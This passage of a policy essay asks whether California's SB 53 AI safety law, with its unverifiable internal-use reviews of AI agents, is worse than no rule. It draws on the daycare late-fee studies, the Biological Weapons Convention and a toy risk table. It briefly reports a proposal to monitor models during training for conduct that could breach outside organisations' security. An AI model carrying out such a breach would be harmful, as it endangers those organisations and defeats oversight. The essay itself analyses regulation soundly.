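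Neither study tests an unenforceable rule. The Israeli parents knew the staff would notice if they came late. The studies are more relevant to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A manager who once feared an unpredictable scandal might now treat a skipped review as a modest expense. The French case suggests that a penalty is less likely to have this effect if it grows with the breach and can end in exclusion. SB 53 has no equivalent of exclusion, such as a power to suspend an agent.

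Deschamps and Pénin also point out that parents come on time partly because they believe other parents do, so seeing others arrive late without penalty can weaken the habit. This supports the worry about contempt for the law, but only where people can see the breach. If a research group secretly skips a review, its own members may learn to take rules lightly, but the breach won't influence other developers, who don't know about it.

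### Has SB 53 done these harms?

SB 53 does not seem to have reassured many people so far. The Midas Project and the chair of a California Assembly committee have publicly questioned whether developers comply. The confidential internal-use summaries may be a greater danger, because officials who receive a reassuring one every three months may ask fewer questions.

Selective enforcement has also become an issue, though not because of SB 53. OpenAI complains that California has singled it out, but the state could have brought its public nuisance and unfair competition claims without SB 53. However, a vague duty, such as the review before "extensive" internal use, gives officials some extra discretion over whom to target. A fixed threshold and published reasons for each case would reduce that discretion.

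SB 53's supporters and targets have mostly kept their interest in strengthening it, which suggests that it has not displaced better rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe the Act as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Illinois copied much of it and added an outside audit. In September 2026 California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to his office. Even OpenAI now calls the Act an "important foundation". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants a duty to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach an outside organisation's security.

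This evidence is limited because nobody can know what California would have done without SB 53. It might have passed a tougher law after the Hugging Face break-in. ARI's concern about Congress also remains, since the draft House package could replace the state laws with weaker federal rules.

### What a dormant duty is good for

A duty that officials can't enforce today may become enforceable later. If an agent causes serious harm, investigators can demand old files they previously had no reason to request. A missing review from the year before is then a breach of the law, not just a bad decision. This possibility may influence managers even when nobody is checking, because they cannot know which agent will cause an incident. In the meantime, the duty also gives legal protection to employees who report a breach and gives careful companies a reason to keep records.

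California's lawsuit supports this reply only modestly, because the suit rests mainly on older laws. SB 53's framework duty could still help the state if OpenAI's files show that the company ignored its own promises. Without such a duty, the state would have to argue that a broken promise was deceptive or dangerous.

Few rules are completely unenforceable. Outsiders can see when a developer hasn't published a framework, and an official with a subpoena can find out that a review was skipped. Only the quality of a review is likely to stay hidden. The objection that officials won't detect breaches therefore applies to only some of the duties in SB 53. Even if nobody can police careless reviews, that is no reason to repeal the duty to publish a framework.

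### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a difficult example for defenders of unverified rules. The treaty, in force since 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

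Critics concluded that the Biological Weapons Convention was worse than ineffective. Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1986 that it was deficient beyond repair. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and site visits, partly because American officials did not believe these would catch a determined cheat.

Defenders of the treaty reply that no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and that most countries have never tried to build them. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States grounds to challenge Moscow after Pasechnik's defection, and their experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991. But the countries that never tried to build these weapons may have stayed away simply because they are hard to control in war.

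The convention was worse than no treaty only if it made the Soviet programme more dangerous or other countries less safe, and the evidence for either is weak. Soviet work on biological weapons began decades before the treaty. The United States had already renounced its own weapons in 1969, so the treaty didn't cause it to disarm while the Soviet Union cheated. It may have made Western governments less watchful, though the American decision could have done that too. The treaty probably did some good, but it failed to restrain the country with the largest programme.

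The lack of inspections also hurt the countries that complied, because they could not prove their compliance. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme's civilian arm, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. Similarly, if an AI developer carries out every review but cannot credibly show it, its rivals may assume that it is cheating and feel justified in doing the same.

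### A model with one honest developer and one cheat

A simple model with invented numbers can show when a rule lowers total risk and when it raises it. Suppose two developers each run 100 projects a year with internal agents. Each project adds 4 points of risk if it is unreviewed and 1 if it is reviewed. Under the rule, the honest developer reviews every project and the cheat reviews none. The extra work slows the honest developer, so 20 of its projects go to the cheat.

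| Situation | Honest developer's risk | Cheat's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No rule, and neither developer reviews | 100 × 4 = 400 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 800 |
| B. Rule, and the honest developer starts reviewing | 80 × 1 = 80 | 120 × 4 = 480 | 560 |
| C. As in B, but the cheat also drops other precautions | 80 × 1 = 80 | 120 × 7 = 840 | 920 |
| D. No rule, but the honest developer reviews anyway | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 500 |
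| E. Rule, which only adds paperwork for the honest developer | 80 × 1 = 80 | 120 × 4 = 480 | 560 |
| F. As in E, but the cheat has to review 20 projects | 80 × 1 = 80 | 20 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 420 | 500 |

If neither developer would review its projects without the rule, the rule reduces total risk from 800 to 560, even though the cheat ignores it. Losing business to the cheat cannot alone make the rule worse than no rule, because even if the honest developer lost all 100 projects, the total would only return to 800.

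False reassurance could reverse this result. Suppose that customers and journalists stop questioning the cheat because they assume the rule is working, and the cheat then drops other precautions. If this raises the risk of each of its projects from 4 points to 7, the total reaches 920. The rule does more harm than good once the risk per project passes 6 points.

The rule can also raise risk without falsely reassuring anyone, if the honest developer was already reviewing its projects. The rule then makes nothing safer, and its paperwork shifts work to the developer that cheats, so the total rises from 500 to 560. This concern is realistic because several leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them.

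Cheaper compliance would reduce that harm. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicts that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help. If the honest developer lost five projects instead of 20, the total would be 515.

A little enforcement would help as well. If officials could make the cheat review 20 of its 120 projects, the total would fall to 500, the same as without the rule. Any further reviews would make the rule worth having.

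The model leaves out much, including the chance that the law leads some cheats to comply. It also assumes that every review reduces risk by the same amount, although a careless one may not reduce it at all.

### When the argument succeeds

An unenforceable rule is worse than none only if its harms outweigh the precautions it adds. That is most likely when breaches stay hidden even after an incident or a lawsuit, and when the companies that ignore the rule are also the most dangerous ones. At least one of these conditions must hold too:

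- The companies that follow the rule were already taking the precautions, so it mainly adds costs and moves work to companies that cheat.
- Officials or the public trust the rule enough to stop asking questions they would otherwise have asked.
- The penalty is so small and predictable that companies treat it as the price of a breach.
- The rule is so vague that officials can accuse almost any company, and no other law already gives them that power.
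- The rule replaces a better one, or blocks one that had a real chance of passing.

A federal duty to "supervise internal agents with appropriate care" could meet several of these conditions if Congress passed it in place of the state laws and required no records, filings or audits. The duty would make careful developers pay lawyers to interpret it without changing what careless developers do. Illinois would also lose its yearly audit, which might have shown which developers were careful.
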